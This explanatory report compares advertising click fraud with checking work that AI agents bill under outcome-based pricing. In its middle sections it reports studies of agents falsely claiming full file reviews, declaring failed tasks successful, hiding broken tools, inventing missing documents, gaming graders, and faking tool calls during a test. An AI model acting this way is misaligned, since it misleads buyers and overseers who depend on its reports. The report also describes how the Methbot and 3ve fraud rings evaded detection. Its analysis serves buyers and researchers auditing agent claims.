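# Verifying Work Claimed by AI Agents: Lessons from Online Advertising Fraud

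## Paying for clicks and paying for agent work

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps with little human direction. In customer support, it might read a complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and write back to the customer. An agent vendor is a company that sells such work. Vendors long charged for access to their software, regardless of what it achieved. A growing number now use outcome-based pricing, which means they charge for each result, such as a resolved support case. The buyer then has to check whether the results on the invoice happened.

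Advertisers have had the same problem since the 1990s. They pay for views, clicks, app installs and sales that begin on other people's websites and phones, and they have only another company's count for much of this activity. Some of the events never happened, and others didn't involve a potential customer. Advertisers have spent decades, with mixed success, learning to detect such events and to argue about who should pay for them. Much of that experience applies to AI agents, but some doesn't, and the differences affect which checks are worth paying for.

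### How an online ad is sold

The simplest ad sale involves an advertiser, who wants customers, and a publisher, who owns a website or app with room for ads. An ad network between them gathers space from many publishers, sells it to many advertisers, and keeps a share of what the advertisers pay. Real chains are often longer, with separate firms acting for the buyer and the seller and an auction between them, and most of these firms also take a cut.

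When a reader opens the publisher's page, code on the page requests an ad from the network. The network picks one, usually by a split-second auction, and logs a view when the ad loads. If the reader clicks, the link typically leads first to the network's server, which logs the click, and then to the advertiser's site. At the end of the month, the network adds up its log, bills the advertiser and pays the publisher.

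The billable event is the event that triggers a payment, and the parties can choose it at different points along this path. An advertiser who pays per view, usually at a price per thousand views, bears the whole risk that nobody cares about the ad. If the advertiser pays per click, the publisher earns nothing from readers who ignore the ad. If the advertiser pays per sale, the publisher earns nothing until somebody buys, so it carries most of the risk.

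Advertisers can't see views and clicks happen, and the parties who can see them gain from a higher count. Suppose an advertiser pays $0.50 a click and the network keeps 30%. A month of 10,000 clicks costs the advertiser $5,000, of which the publisher gets $3,500 and the network $1,500. If a script made 2,000 of those clicks, the advertiser has wasted $1,000, with $700 going to the publisher and $300 to the network. The network may have done nothing wrong, but it also keeps the click log. It has some reason to remove bad clicks, because advertisers leave networks they distrust, but it loses $0.15 that month for each click it removes.

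Click fraud is clicking on ads, by hand or by script, without interest in the ad, to earn money or drain a competitor's budget. Invalid traffic is broader and covers every view or click that an advertiser should not have to pay for, including those from bots that identify themselves, such as search engine crawlers, and those from bots disguised as people.

Sales are harder for others to fake than clicks because the advertiser records them itself, but its records don't show who brought the customer in. Attribution is the rule that decides which party gets the credit and payment for a result. One common rule gives everything to the last ad the customer clicked. Attribution fraud is claiming credit for a real result that one did not cause. For example, a website can secretly plant its tracking code in the browsers of people who were going to buy anyway, then collect a commission on their purchases.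 Paying per sale instead of per click therefore gives others more reason to steal credit for real sales.

### How agent work is sold

The oldest unit in business software is the seat, a licence for one human user. Zendesk's *Pricing for the #1 AI customer service solution* lists seats for support staff at $19 to $115 a month, paid yearly. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists unmetered employee use of Agentforce agents at $125 per user per month. Seats make sense when a person uses the software, but the analyst Craig Durr argues in TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* that they no longer reflect the work once an agent answers customers directly.

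A vendor can instead charge by the token, a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Token prices closely follow the vendor's computing costs. But they confuse most buyers outside technical departments, according to Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook*, an investor's guide for founders.

Salesforce (2025) introduced per-action pricing, charging $0.10 for each action an agent performs, such as updating a customer's record. In one of the company's examples, a customer asks where an order is and the agent performs two actions, checking the customer's identity and fetching the order, for a total of $0.20. But Yaron Schneider points out in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Per-Action Pricing Is Especially Bad for AI Agents* that the framework around the model often handles retries and recovery automatically, so the person paying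 may have little idea how many actions a run will trigger.

Other vendors charge for the whole conversation. Google Cloud's *Customer Experience Agent Studio Pricing* lists a price of $0.50 per session, whether by chat or voice, and Salesforce still lists $2 per conversation.

The buyer pays for each of these units whether or not the customer got any help. Outcome-based pricing ties payment to the result. The consulting firm Bain distinguishes an output, such as an updated record, from an outcome, such as a completed business process, by asking who carries the risk of poor quality. If the vendor gets paid even when the work is useless, the buyer has bought an output.

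The table below shows four vendors' list prices for support work in late 2026. Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin, formerly named Intercom, on September 10 (Salesforce, 2026). The terms come from Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent*, Salesforce's price list, and the announcement by HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software. Abbas (2026) found Zendesk's rates on the company's price page in September and reported them in *How Much Does Zendesk AI Cost in 2026?* Abbas works for a competitor, but Durr quotes the same two figures.

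| Vendor | Billable event | Price per event |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | A resolution, a handoff to staff that the buyer has set up, or a rejected sales prospect | $0.99 |
| HubSpot | A resolved conversation | $0.50 |
| Salesforce (Help Agent) | A resolution | $2.00 |
| Zendesk | A "verified" resolution | $1.50 if bought in advance, $2.00 otherwise |

The highest price is four times the lowest, but the prices are not strictly comparable because the vendors define a resolution differently. Customers' bills can also depend on more than these prices, since Fin has a minimum of 50 outcomes a month and Zendesk also charges for seats.

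HubSpot's new pricing gives it a direct financial incentive to count failed conversations as resolved. Until April 2026, the company charged $1.00 for every conversation its support agent handled, whether or not the agent resolved it. It now charges $0.50, and only for resolved conversations, which HubSpot puts at 65% of the total. At that rate, a buyer pays $32.50 for a hundred conversations that used to cost $100. But HubSpot now earns an extra $0.50 for each failure it counts as a success, which would have earned it nothing directly under the old pricing.

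The gap is wider in Fin's price list. The same agent can also screen sales prospects against criteria the buyer has written. Fin charges $0.99 when the agent rejects a prospect and $9.99 when it accepts one and routes it onward. The agent's own verdict therefore determines the price, and Fin earns about ten times as much from an acceptance. Nothing suggests that Fin abuses this, and a buyer whose sales staff kept meeting worthless prospects would soon notice.

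Vendors also do much of the counting. At Zendesk, a language model reads the text of a finished conversation and decides whether the customer's request was satisfactorily resolved, and Zendesk charges only for conversations that pass. To the company's credit, this check can only reduce the bill, but the seller is still using its own model to grade its own agent. Durr makes a more general complaint in TechTarget that the party sending the invoice also chooses the measure used to represent a solved problem.

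Outcome-based pricing has begun to reach model developers. On August 30, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had, in recent months, let some major customers choose to pay only for completed tasks, such as handling a support interaction. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* attributed the report to a source familiar with the matter. OpenAI had not announced the arrangement, and TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* described the prices, terms and customers as unknown.

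Estimates of how common the practice is vary with who is surveyed and how. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), a survey of more than 300 executives at software companies that build AI products, found that 23% used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. SaaStr noted that an earlier edition put the figure at 2% in the second quarter of 2025. Most of these companies combine it with other pricing models. The average was 1.7 models per company, and subscriptions remained the most common. Among buyers, Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* puts the figure at 18.7% of 830 enterprise respondents in the first half of 2026.

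Those two surveys agree on roughly a fifth, but the share is much smaller under a stricter definition. Bratton's *ServiceNow and FedEx Reflect the Great AI Pricing Divide* reports that only 5% of 230 enterprise software firms charge for AI primarily by outcome, while 31% expect to by the middle of 2029. Vendors' forecasts of their own pricing may be unreliable, particularly as buyers may not want outcome-based pricing. The investment firm Activant Capital cites a Piper Sandler survey in which just 7% of enterprises preferred it. Together, these figures suggest that many vendors offer outcome-based pricing, few depend on it, and its share is rising quickly from a low base.

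### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| | Online advertising | Agent work | Same problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing one event | Almost nothing | Very little | Yes |
| Who counts | Publisher or ad network | Usually the vendor | Yes |
| Who earns more on a higher count | Publisher, network, other middlemen | Vendor, and any middleman paid by volume | Yes |
| Who the sellers are | Very many publishers, often unknown to the advertiser | Usually a few vendors, named and under contract | No |
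| Where the event leaves a record | Mostly on other companies' servers | Often in the buyer's own database | In part |
| Why reports are false | Often intent | Error, learned habit or intent | No |

Clicks and claims of agent work are both cheap to fake. A script can make a click for a tiny fraction of what the advertiser pays for it, and the log entry looks much like any other. An agent can write "your refund is on its way" at the same cost whether or not there is a refund. When true and false events cost about the same to produce and can't be distinguished in the seller's log, the price of an event does not keep false ones out. Middlemen make this worse in both trades. Like an ad network, a firm that resells an agent, or installs one for a share of the fees, earns money on each event and loses a little whenever someone disallows one.

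An advertiser's money may go to thousands of websites whose owners it has never heard of, and a publisher expelled from one network can come back under another name. A company that buys agent work, by contrast, usually has one vendor or a handful, with a signed contract and a reputation to lose. The buyer can write a right of inspection into the contract, withhold payment, or sue. Advertisers have some of these remedies against a network, but seldom against the website where the clicks took place.

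The buyer's second advantage is access to the database. When an agent issues a refund or changes a delivery address, the change should appear in a system the buyer owns and can check. An advertiser who pays for clicks has only a partial equivalent, since it can see visitors arrive at its site but they may be bots. Some agent vendors also run the database, however. HubSpot promotes as a strength that its agents work inside its own customer records, and this probably does help them answer customers well. But it makes the bill harder to verify, because the same company hosts both the claim and the record that should confirm it. And many agent tasks, especially answering questions, change no record.

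False clicks and false reports from agents can also differ in intent. A false click is often someone's deliberate attempt to make money. A false report is a claim to have done work that was not done, whether through error, learned habit or a wish to deceive. For example, an agent can misread an error message as a success and report a refund that never went through, without anyone at the vendor intending this or even knowing about it.

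Threats work less well on a mistaken agent than on a publisher, who may behave for fear of expulsion. A penalty clause can't deter a language model and can only push the vendor to fix the agent. But a mistaken agent isn't trying to evade the buyer's checks, as a click fraudster is, so a check that catches an error today has a fair chance of catching it next month. Error and fraud can still be hard to tell apart. If a vendor's engineers compare two versions of an agent and keep whichever one bills more resolved cases, they may end up with the version that declares success too readily. To the buyer, this would look much like fraud, even though nobody had decided to cheat.

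### A retailer's contract

A hypothetical retailer receives 100,000 support conversations a month. The figures for its contract are illustrative. Its agent vendor bills 60,000 of the conversations as resolved, at $1.00 each, and passes the rest to the retailer's staff without charge. The invoice comes to $60,000 a month, or $720,000 a year.

These terms are close to market terms. The price falls between HubSpot's $0.50 and Salesforce's $2.00. A 60% resolution rate is slightly below the 65% that HubSpot advertises and well below the 76% average that Salesforce gives for Fin.

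Suppose that 3,000 of the 60,000 cases billed as resolved, or 5%, were not resolved. The retailer has then overpaid by $3,000 for the month. At Google Cloud's rate of $0.50 a session, it would have paid $50,000 for the same service, and mislabeling those 3,000 cases would not have changed the bill. But that price would have covered all 100,000 conversations, including those the agent failed to finish. Paying per resolved case spares the retailer the cost of unfinished conversations, but requires it to check how many cases were resolved.

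In some cases, the fee is the smaller part of what the retailer loses. If the agent tells a customer that an $80 refund is on its way and never issues it, the vendor has collected one dollar, but the retailer has an angry customer, a second conversation to pay for, and possibly a dispute with the customer's bank.

In 20,000 of the 60,000 billed cases, the agent changed a record, for example by issuing a refund or cancelling an order. The retailer owns the system of record for these cases, the database that serves as the authoritative record of what happened. Its payment ledger, for instance, shows whether a refund was paid. These cases make up $20,000 of the monthly invoice. In the other 40,000, the agent answered a question about sizes, delivery times or how to return a pair of shoes, and no ledger shows whether the answer was right or helped the customer. As Durr remarks in TechTarget,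 the customer who could say has already left. These cases account for $40,000 a month, two thirds of the invoice.

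## How often AI agents report work they did not do

The number of false reports on an invoice depends on how often the agent fails and how often it reports success after failing. Under outcome-based pricing, an agent that fails on a third of its cases but reports every failure adds nothing false to the bill. If an agent fails on only one case in twenty but always reports success, one in twenty lines on the bill is false. Most published figures give only the share of failures that were reported as successes, so a reader who mistakes this for a share of all work will overestimate how common false reports are.

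### Reviews of files the agent never opened

An agent overclaims when it reports work that its own record of actions shows it did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure this, and ran twelve models on five file-review jobs (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). In one job, the agent had to decide from 221 source files whether a payments service was ready for release. In another, it had to check 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. The tools worked, and nobody pressured the agents or told them to lie. The prompt asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review, so an agent that skipped files could still report honestly by saying so.

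Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code. That left 1,140 runs.

The researchers used a lenient test of whether an agent had read a file. A file counted as read if the output of the agent's tools contained at least one line found only in that file. An agent that searched a whole folder for the word "password" and got back one such line therefore received credit for reading the file it came from. A script checked this from the transcript, without any AI judgement. An AI judge then compared the agent's final report with the list of unread files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it, or falsely claimed a full review. This second step is less objective, but when the researchers repeated it eight times for each run, the judge gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases.

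Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they misled the user, either by making a false claim (52.8%) or by not disclosing the omission (27.5%). So agents misled the user in about 55% of all runs.

In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports are harder for a buyer to dispute because they omit the skipped work without saying anything false. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them.

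The table gives the results by model. All columns except the last are percentages of all the model's runs.

| Model | Left a file unread | Falsely claimed a full review | Kept silent about the gap | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 36% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 31% | 8% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 35% | 5% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 39% | 1% | 75% |
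| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 8% | 54% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 42% | 5% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 48% | 14% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs only) | 100% | 55% | 30% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 42% | 15% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 28% | 46% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 34% | 22% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 44% | 31% | 96% |

Agents that finished more of their work were not more likely to disclose what they left undone. GPT-5.6-sol finished slightly more of its reviews than Claude Opus 5, but when it fell short it almost never told the user. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but often failed to mention unfinished work, so a contract clause that penalised only false statements would rarely penalise it.

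The misreporting also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files, such as a payments service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the rest still needed review. The 32.4% is itself high, partly because the reading test is so lenient that 17.8% of the runs that passed it covered less than half of the lines.

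In a further experiment, the researchers required some agents to hand parts of the job to subagents, copies that each work on a share of the task, and forbade others to do so. With subagents, the share of incomplete runs with misleading accounts rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But misleading accounts fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs because far fewer runs were incomplete, so a buyer would prefer the agents that used subagents.

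These rates are not forecasts for ordinary support work. Smyth and colleagues used large, deeply nested collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour. They also used mainly Claude Opus to test the jobs while developing them, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Changes missing from the database

The retailer's agent mostly handles short tasks, and its refunds and cancellations can be checked against a database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied similar tasks using public results from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service cases. A language model plays the customer, the agent can change bookings or orders, and a program checks whether the database ends in the correct state. The agents ran on models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

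Advani counted false successes, meaning claims of completion that the state of the system contradicts. In the airline tasks, agents failed 393 of 1,797 runs, and 45% of those failures were false successes, or about 9.8% of all airline runs. In the retail tasks, agents failed 895 of 4,029 runs, and 47% of those failures were false successes, or about 10.4% of all retail runs. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% of failures were false successes.

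A buyer who pays for claimed results also needs to know what share of the claims are false. Agents completed 1,404 of the airline tasks. If a vendor had billed for those and the 177 false successes, 11.2% of the 1,581 cases on the invoice would have been false.

Advani counts a run as a false success if the database was wrong at the end and the agent's last message contained phrases such as "has been processed" without any admission of failure. A human check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them. But the label also covers honest mistakes, such as when an agent cancels the right booking, refunds the wrong amount and confidently reports success. The rates are therefore too high as a measure of deception. This matters less for billing, since the buyer didn't get the agreed result whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

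The share of failures reported as successes also varied widely between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview across all the tau2-bench tasks. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but Advani found that it often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani found that agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failed AppWorld runs where they gave a verdict on their own work. AppWorld is a set of tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all much older than anything a vendor would sell today, so the figure is a poor guide to current rates. The agents recorded their verdicts by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, and Advani's counts imply that about 71% of the "success" entries were false. A status field in a vendor's product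 is still the agent's own claim, just as a closing message is.

Government testers have seen the same behaviour in customer support tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. Its twelve tasks included refund requests and delivery queries. The testers were looking for data leaks, but when they reviewed the runs, they also found that what agents claimed to have done did not always match what they did.

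### Obstacles left unmentioned

Sometimes an agent cannot do a task because a system is down or a file is missing. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 200 tasks with a broken tool, a missing document or a file that did not contain the answer, and checked whether the agent disclosed the problem.

When the tool for reading files was broken, agents failed to report this in 62.5% of cases on average, with a range from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. In another version, the same folder also contained a readable file with a similar name. In 53.6% of cases, agents answered from the wrong file without saying so. When the user asked for a document that did not exist online, agents invented it and saved it under the requested name in 45% of cases, without any hint that it was made up. These tasks were all designed to fail, so the rates should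 be compared with Advani's shares of failures, not with shares of all tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions for three of the worst-performing models. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual cut the concealment rate from 64% to 25% for one model, from 78% to 30% for another, and from 83% to 50% for the third. Removing the requirement for a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list, also lowered the rate by 22 to 40 percentage points. Business software often requires such formats. A form with no field for "could not complete" may by itself cause some false reports, and a vendor can easily add one.

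OpenAI has also tried to address the problem in training. Smyth and colleagues, citing the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document describing how it tested the model, report that OpenAI trained its models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 never concealed that a requested document did not exist, but it hid a broken file reader in 62.5% of cases. The later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The training on impossible tasks apparently did not carry over to tasks that were merely long.

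Both OpenAI and Anthropic now test, before release, whether their models report work they did not do. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "overclaiming success" among the faults seen in coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of deception in coding and of how the model behaves when its search tool is broken.

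Newer models have not improved on every such test. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this behaviour, which it calls "Blocker Deception".

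A vendor can switch to a newer model during a contract. The new model may resolve more cases but be less likely to report the ones it can't. An error rate measured in March may be out of date by June, and the buyer won't know unless the vendor has to announce the change. If the developer put its fix in the instructions of its own product, as with Codex, a vendor that builds a different product on the same model may not have the fix.

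### Why agents misreport

Some false reports are plain errors. In the proof-review job, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form, apparently without noticing the change, and reported that every step was justified. Another source of error, according to Guo and colleagues, is that a failed tool often returns only a short line of text, which the agent can treat as a minor glitch and work around.

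The Sonnet 5 run that opened one proof out of 240 probably did not misreport its work by mistake, since its own working text recorded what it had opened. The logs that Guo and colleagues collected contain similar cases, in which an agent searched, found nothing, and then gave the user a specific figure.

Agents also tend to stop early. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which training on short tasks led agents to quit too soon on longer ones. Advani's AppWorld data partly fit this. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, against 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, the agents that falsely claimed success had made more calls, 51 against 34, so they had not simply given up. Early stopping can explain why an agent left work unfinished, but not why it claimed success when it could have told the user that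 it had stopped.

The third explanation concerns training. Developers improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader that sees only the final report can't distinguish a finished job from a convincing account of one, and may mark down an agent that admits it left something undone. Smyth and colleagues propose this as a possible cause of overclaiming but did not test it. They cite OpenAI, which traced false claims that an earlier model, o3, made about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also describe how overclaiming could arise without false claims being rewarded. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always finished them, the model never had to learn the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have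 finished it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that bears on this explanation in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of one model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

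The researchers did this with versions of o3 saved at different points in training. With an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy broke it 24% of the time. With a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on its belief about the grader.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce such a dependence, because the two copies differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership. It is weaker evidence about commercial agents, because the tested versions had received no safety training and the task forced a conflict that most support cases never involve. Better graders might reduce false reports, since the late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that honesty earned the reward (the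 9% result).

An agent that has learned to satisfy a grader may also try to deceive one. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. The agents expected someone to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. This case was unusual and very different from routine work such as handling refunds. Still, a buyer can't assume that an agent that misreports its work will always leave an accurate record of its actions.

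### From unpaid tests to a paid contract

The agents in these studies made false reports even though nobody paid them per report, so error and training alone can produce false reports. The studies don't show whether payment makes such reports more common. The vendor receives the fee, so any effect would come through how the vendor builds, tunes and bills for its agent, which none of the studies examined.

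They also tested models with general-purpose software around them rather than the finished products that support vendors sell. A vendor may add its own checks and limit the agent to a few familiar tasks, both of which should lower the rate. But real customers are less orderly than simulated ones, which may raise it.

The retailer can still use the two rates to make a rough first estimate. Let *f* be the share of tasks the agent fails and *s* the share of those failures that it reports as successes. If the vendor bills every claimed success, the false share of the bill is *fs* / (1 − *f* + *fs*). The table applies this formula to the 20,000 billed cases in which the agent changed a record. All figures are illustrative. They use the 21.9% failure rate from Advani's airline tasks and vary only *s*, which is set to the lowest model's rate in that study, the airline average and the highest model's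 rate.

| Failures reported as successes (*s*) | False share of the bill | False cases among 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 3.5% | 700 |
| 45% | 11.2% | 2,240 |
| 79% | 18.1% | 3,620 |

A more capable agent lowers the false share even if it is no more honest. With *s* at 45%, halving the failure rate brings that share down to about 5%. But the retailer can't work out either rate from the invoice, because failures reported as successes look the same as real successes.

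The studies provide no comparable rate for the 40,000 conversations in which the agent only answered a question. Advani's method requires a database to check the agent's claims against, and OverclaimBench measured whether agents had read the files, not whether a customer got the right answer about a return.

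## When false reporting pays, and who wants to stop it

A vendor that bills per resolved case earns an extra fee whenever its agent reports a failure as a success. A buyer can use the fee, the cost of faking a success, the chance of detection and the penalty to estimate how strong the temptation is.

### The break-even detection rate

Let *p* be the fee for one billable event and *c* the vendor's cost of producing a false one. Let *d* be the chance that the buyer catches a false report before paying for it, and *F* any further penalty that follows, such as a contractual fine or lost business. With probability 1 − *d*, the report gets through and the vendor collects *p*. With probability *d*, the vendor collects nothing and loses *F*. It has spent *c* either way, so a false report pays on average when

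(1 − *d*)*p* − *dF* > *c*

Solving for *d* gives the detection rate at which the vendor breaks even:

*d* = (*p* − *c*) / (*p* + *F*)

If the buyer catches a larger share than this, the vendor loses money on false reports. The table applies the formula to the retailer's $1.00 fee, and all its figures are illustrative. The middle column assumes that inventing a whole conversation costs the vendor $0.05 in computing. In the last column, the agent has handled a real conversation and failed, so reporting it as a success costs nothing extra.

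| Further penalty (*F*) | Break-even *d*, invented conversation | Break-even *d*, failure reported as success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% |
| $5 | about 16% | about 17% |
| $20 | about 4.5% | about 4.8% |

In the first row, the buyer only refuses to pay for the false reports it finds, so the vendor risks nothing but a fee it had no right to. Even if the retailer caught 90% of invented conversations, each one would still earn the vendor five cents on average. Failures relabelled as successes are probably more common, and the vendor would gain from them unless the retailer caught every one.

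With a $20 penalty, the retailer needs to catch only about one false report in twenty. But the penalty has to grow with the fee. For a $10 event, close to what Fin charges for an accepted sales prospect, a $5 penalty leaves the break-even detection rate at 66%. The penalty also has to be larger when detection is poor. If the retailer expects to catch one invented conversation in a hundred, it needs a penalty of $94.

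Some of *F* may exist even without a clause in the contract. Suppose the vendor makes $200,000 a year in profit from the retailer, and each false report the retailer catches raises the chance of losing the account by one in 10,000. The vendor then loses an expected $20 of annual profit for each false report caught. A retailer that would find it slow and expensive to switch vendors can't count on this, because the vendor also knows that switching would be hard.

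The same quantities determine what a vendor gains by fixing an agent that makes honest mistakes. For each false report the vendor eliminates, it gives up (1 − *d*)*p* in fees and avoids *dF* in penalties. The retailer's illustrative invoice includes 3,000 false cases a month. At a detection rate of 10% and with no penalty, eliminating them all would cost the vendor $2,700 a month in fees. With a $20 penalty, the vendor would gain a net $3,300 a month, which might pay for an engineer's time.

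### What it cost to fake an audience

Two criminal cases in Brooklyn give some idea of how cheap it can be to fake an event. From September 2014 to December 2016, Aleksandr Zhukov ran a company that posed as an ad network. Other networks paid it to place ads, mainly videos, on websites. Zhukov instead rented more than 2,000 servers in commercial data centres and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, in *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud Scheme* (2021). He passed the pages off as those of more than 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times.

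The scheme became known as Methbot. Its software imitated people by moving a fake mouse, scrolling, stopping videos midway and appearing to be signed in to Facebook. Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet, and registered them in the names of large American internet providers, which made the servers look like home computers.

On one day in October 2016, the group recorded more than $56,000 in revenue from more than 16 million fake views, according to the *Indictment* (2018) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York. That is about a third of a cent per view, so the average cost must have been lower for the scheme to make money. Much of the expense was in writing the software and setting up the servers, after which each additional view cost almost nothing. An agent vendor doesn't even need that preparation,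 because its product already writes plausible support conversations.

A second scheme, 3ve, used other people's computers. Between December 2015 and October 2018, Sergey Ovsyannikov and Yevgeniy Timchenko helped run a network of more than 1.7 million computers infected with malicious software. Hidden browsers on these computers loaded ads without the owners noticing. Businesses paid more than $29 million for the fake views, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud* (2019), compared with more than $7 million in the Methbot case.

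Both groups also worked to keep *d* low. According to the indictment, Zhukov boasted in October 2016 after finding that a security company's software did not flag the servers. The 3ve group checked more than 9.7 million IP addresses over about four months to learn which ones security companies had flagged. Ovsyannikov warned others not to send traffic from flagged machines to ad sellers that relied on those companies. A detection rate measured on last year's fraud can therefore overstate how much of this year's fraud is caught. A buyer of agent work could likewise overestimate its detection rate if the vendor learns exactly which reports the buyer checks and how.

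In November 2021, a federal judge sentenced Zhukov to ten years in prison and ordered the forfeiture of $3,827,493. In *United States v. Zhukov* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the judgment, including the estimate that advertisers lost $7.6 million. Ovsyannikov and Timchenko pleaded guilty in 2019 and faced maximum terms of 42 and 40 years. Ovsyannikov also agreed to give up Swiss bank accounts holding more than $8 million.

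These penalties were heavy, but they came late and reached few people. Methbot ran for over two years before a private security firm exposed it, and Zhukov was sentenced almost five years after that. When prosecutors unsealed charges against eight people in 2018, five were still at large (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, 2018). A fraudster would therefore have heavily discounted the risk of prison. A $20 contractual penalty is tiny, but a buyer can impose it within weeks on a vendor whose address it knows. It can also apply to honest mistakes, whereas a fraud prosecution requires proof of intent.

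### Whether ad networks gain from fraud

Ad networks and search engines earn money from the fake clicks they fail to filter out. In 2006, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, suggested that one solution to click fraud was to "let it happen", because the market would correct itself as advertisers noticed that some clicks were worthless and paid less for all of them. *Click Fraud* (Wilbur and Zhu, 2009) examined this argument with a model of a search engine's ad auction.

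In the model, two advertisers bid for a single ad slot. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid for each click. The winner can also cap the number of clicks it will pay for, much as real advertisers set budgets. If the clicks reach the cap, the winner drops out and its rival gets the slot for free.

Suppose the slot brings 1,000 genuine clicks a week, worth $1.00 each to the lower bidder. Without fraud, the lower bidder offers $1.00 and the search engine earns $1,000. If there are also 250 fake clicks a week and both advertisers know about them, one click in five is fake, so the lower bidder cuts its offer by a fifth, to $0.80. The winner pays $0.80 for each of the 1,250 clicks, and the search engine again earns $1,000. Schmidt's argument holds in this case, because advertisers who know that *x*% of clicks are fraudulent cut their bids by *x*%, which leaves revenue unchanged.

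Wilbur and Zhu then made the amount of fraud uncertain. The average stays at 250 fake clicks a week, but each week has a three-in-four chance of none and a one-in-four chance of 1,000. If both advertisers value a genuine click at $1.00, the winner protects itself with a cap of 1,000 clicks. In a week with fraud, half the clicks are fake, so the winner drops out after getting only 500 genuine ones, and its rival gets the other 500 for nothing. This makes losing the auction more attractive than before, so bids fall to $0.75 and the search engine earns only $750 a week.

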